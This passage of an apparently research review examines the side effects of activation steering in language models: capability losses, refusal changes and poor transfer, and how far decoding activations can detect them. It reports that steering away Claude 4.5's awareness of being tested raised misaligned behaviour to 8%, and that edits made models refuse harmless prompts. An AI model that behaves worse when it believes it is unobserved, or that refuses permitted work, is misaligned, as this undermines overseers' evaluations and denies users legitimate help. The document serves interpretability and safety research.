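O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals by the edited model in any of the three benchmarks. On the multiple-choice exam questions, the model picked option C far more often than the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar edit lowered accuracy on the exam questions from 68% to 59%.

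To check whether refusal caused the losses, they strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead. This sometimes reduced accuracy even more, and in one answer Alan Turing was the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore probably come from forcing a feature to be strongly active on every input, whatever the feature represents. Decoding the activations for a maths question after the philosophy edit might well have produced text containing some philosophy. That would be a useful sign that the edit was too strong, but it wouldn't show how many sums the model now got wrong.

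Smaller edits can also reduce abilities that nobody tested when choosing the edits. Raj selected edits that lowered accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points on three question sets, then tested them on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. Only 14 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction showed a clear loss individually, partly because the test had just 64 questions, so each was worth 1.6 points. The edits also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by an average of 6.63%, and stronger edits raised it more.

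Hao and colleagues report that steering worsened perplexity on almost every topic they tried in Llama 3 8B, but their measure would show this for nearly any edit. They had the unedited model answer questions and then calculated how likely the steered model was to give the same answers. If p is the unedited model, q the steered one and y an answer sampled from p, the average of

log p(y) − log q(y)

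is the KL divergence between them, which is never negative. Even an edit that changed only what it was supposed to change would make the old answers less likely. Raj's perplexity result is better evidence of damage, because people wrote the Wikipedia text, and an edit could in principle have made it more predictable.

Hao and colleagues varied the number of examples used to make difference-of-means vectors, which they applied at a strength of 2. In the 8-billion-parameter model, vectors made from a single example lowered scores on the MMLU exam by 30.7%, while those made from 89 examples raised them by 3.7%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, scores fell by 60.0% with one example and by 8.4% with 89. Averaging over more examples clearly helped. Hao and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist damage better. Their scores for coherent writing support this, but the larger model's MMLU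 scores suffered more than the smaller model's.

Several studies found that steering caused little or no loss of performance. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) tested vectors for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Llama 2 7B Chat. MMLU accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% without steering. The largest drop was about nine extra mistakes on 1,710 questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moral concepts preserved MMLU accuracy across the main range of strengths it tested. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites an earlier study in which vectors at ordinary strengths reduced performance by only a couple of percentage points.

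In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) compared five ways of making models refuse fewer harmless requests. Across four models, general ability fell significantly only in Qwen 7B with a vector learned by training, which cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. But each test used only 500 questions, and three other losses of 7 or 8 points didn't count as significant. Apart from the Qwen case, accuracy on GSM8K changed by −4 to +7 points, so the maths losses Raj found aren't universal.

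Moderate edits can leave exam scores almost unchanged, so steering does not always make a model less capable. But an unchanged MMLU score is only weak evidence that an edit has no other side effects.

### Changes in safety behaviour

Goyal and Daumé, among others, have found that edits can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the usual safety tests show little change.

Edits can also make a model too cautious. When O'Brien and colleagues set their refusal feature to 12, refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% to 68% on one benchmark and from 22% to 46% on another. Even at a setting of 10, the model refused 41% of safe prompts on the first benchmark. The safe prompts included questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Decoding the edited activation for that question into text might reveal the side effect if the result was a request for violence.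 But the result might still be the original question if the edit made the model refuse without changing how it represented the user's request.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) uses the term "entanglement" for cases where an attempt to improve one safety behaviour affects another. It notes that the problem also occurs when developers change a model's weights. For example, training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can make it less safe. Comparing an activation edit only with the original model may make editing look unusually risky, because the realistic alternative is often more training, which can also have side effects.

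Edits that suppress a model's awareness of being tested are harder to classify. Mishra and colleagues recount that Anthropic found Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress this awareness, unsafe behaviour increased, and the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8% with one vector.

If the vector only made the model stop suspecting a test, the increase isn't a side effect, because the researchers wanted to measure how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real. But the vector might also have weakened something else, such as the model's recognition that a request was harmful. This is plausible because safety tests often contain harmful requests, so examples of tests may also differ from examples of ordinary use in how harmful the requests are. The 8% also comes from a single vector, and Mishra and colleagues don't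 give a rate for random vectors of the same length.

Checking for side effects may be one of the better uses for decoding. An autoencoder that translates activations into text has already detected changes in evaluation awareness after steering. Researchers could check whether its descriptions also stop mentioning harm, deception or a victim. If they did, the steered model's higher rate of misbehaviour would be poor evidence of how the unedited model acts outside tests. Finding no such change would be only weakly reassuring, because the same decoder often missed test awareness that the model had stated outright.

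### Edits that work only on familiar inputs

An edit can succeed on questions like those used to build it and fail elsewhere. Hao and colleagues made steering vectors for honesty, political bias, power-seeking and several personality traits from a standard set of two-choice questions. On new questions from the same set, positive steering worked up to a strength of about 2 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and about 6 in the 70-billion-parameter version. They then tested the vectors on 540 questions meant to resemble real requests, including open-ended ones such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. The vectors had no obvious effect on the behaviours, but stronger steering still made the answers less coherent.

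A language model wrote the test questions, and the judge, Llama 3 70B, was also one of the two models being tested. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Given these weaknesses, it is safer to conclude that the vectors transferred badly to this set of questions than that steering never works on new ones.

Raj tested sycophancy vectors made from questions about politics on questions about language research, and vice versa, and found that they partly transferred. The answers moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, clearly in 9. Vectors that worked well on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other. Vectors meant to reduce or increase hallucination, the invention of false information, moved answers on TruthfulQA in the intended direction in 7 of 8 cases.

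Results were less consistent when the models wrote freely. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, lowering the score from 2.29 to 1.35 in one direction and raising it to 2.77 in the other. But steering in either direction raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08, so an edit that reduced hallucination in multiple-choice questions slightly increased it in free text. In a few cases Llama 3.1 also kept writing until it hit the length limit, a failure that a two-choice test can't detect.

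Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicted their memory, which is useful if the passage contains more recent information. The edit worked, and the models could still answer from memory when they had no passage. But on unfamiliar inputs, irrelevant material in a passage misled the steered models more often than the unedited ones. The edit had apparently made the models rely on the passage more, whether or not it was relevant.

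Decoding at the edit site could be misleading in cases like these, because the decoder might just detect the added vector on unfamiliar questions too. If the concept appeared at a later, unedited token for familiar questions but not for unfamiliar ones, researchers would know that the edit's effect on unfamiliar questions was disappearing inside the network.

### Which side effects a decoded input can show

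Decoding an edited activation gives an input the model might have received, so it can reveal side effects that resemble a change in the input, such as a different topic, language, profession or tone. In principle, it would show immigration in an anti-abortion vector, philosophy in a maths question and soldiers in a vector for courage. The usual controls are still needed because the decoder can add such changes itself, as it may have done when biographies with gender erased were decoded as mostly male.

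Changes in how a model answers are harder to detect by decoding, because the same question can lead to either a detailed answer or a terse one. An inverter might reflect the change by adding "explain in detail" to the decoded prompt, but it might equally reproduce the prompt unchanged.

Ong and colleagues came close to testing how well activations reveal changes of this kind. They trained a linear probe for each behaviour on ordinary, unedited answers, reading activations four or five layers after the edit site. They then compared three predictions of the side effects. The first applied the probes directly to the steering vector v. The second used a matrix W, also learned from unedited text, to estimate what the layers in between would do to the vector. For a behaviour with probe r, the prediction was

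⟨Wv, r⟩.

The intermediate layers can reverse an edit's predicted effect. Suppose the edit is v = (1, 0) and the probe is r = (0.2, 1). Applying the probe directly to v gives 0.2, a slight increase in the behaviour. If the layers turn v into (1, −0.5), the prediction becomes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, a decrease.

The third prediction didn't estimate anything about the layers. It applied the probes to the actual change in activations after steering. The table shows how well each prediction ranked the side effects of a new vector, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship:

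| What the probes read | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steering vector alone | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| The vector after estimated changes by later layers | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| The actual change in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| For comparison, a repeat of the behavioural measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Reading the real edited activations gave some information about the side effects, but far less than scoring the answers again. These figures cover only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably in unedited text. Decoders that write text might do better than linear probes, or reveal a change that nobody thought to look for. But they would have to describe the change in words, and a small shift in style could easily be lost among the changes the decoder itself introduces. For the largest predicted effects, the second method is good enough to suggest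 what to test. It got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

Some side effects concern only what the model does with a prompt. An edit may make the model tend to pick option C, get distracted by an irrelevant passage or write without stopping, or it may raise the rate of misbehaviour from almost nothing to 8%. A decoded description might occasionally mention an intention to do one of these things, but a decoded prompt has no obvious place for it.

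Lost arithmetic ability is the clearest example of a side effect that decoding can miss. Suppose the prompt is "17 × 24 =" and an edit damages the steps by which later layers reach 408. The edited activation can still contain both numbers and the multiplication sign, so an accurate inverter would write "17 × 24 =" before and after the edit. Its output would change only if the edit had altered the question itself, for example by turning 17 into 18. Even then, the change could be a decoding error, because current text decoders often get numbers wrong without any edit. Finding the loss requires giving the edited model arithmetic problems and checking its answers.
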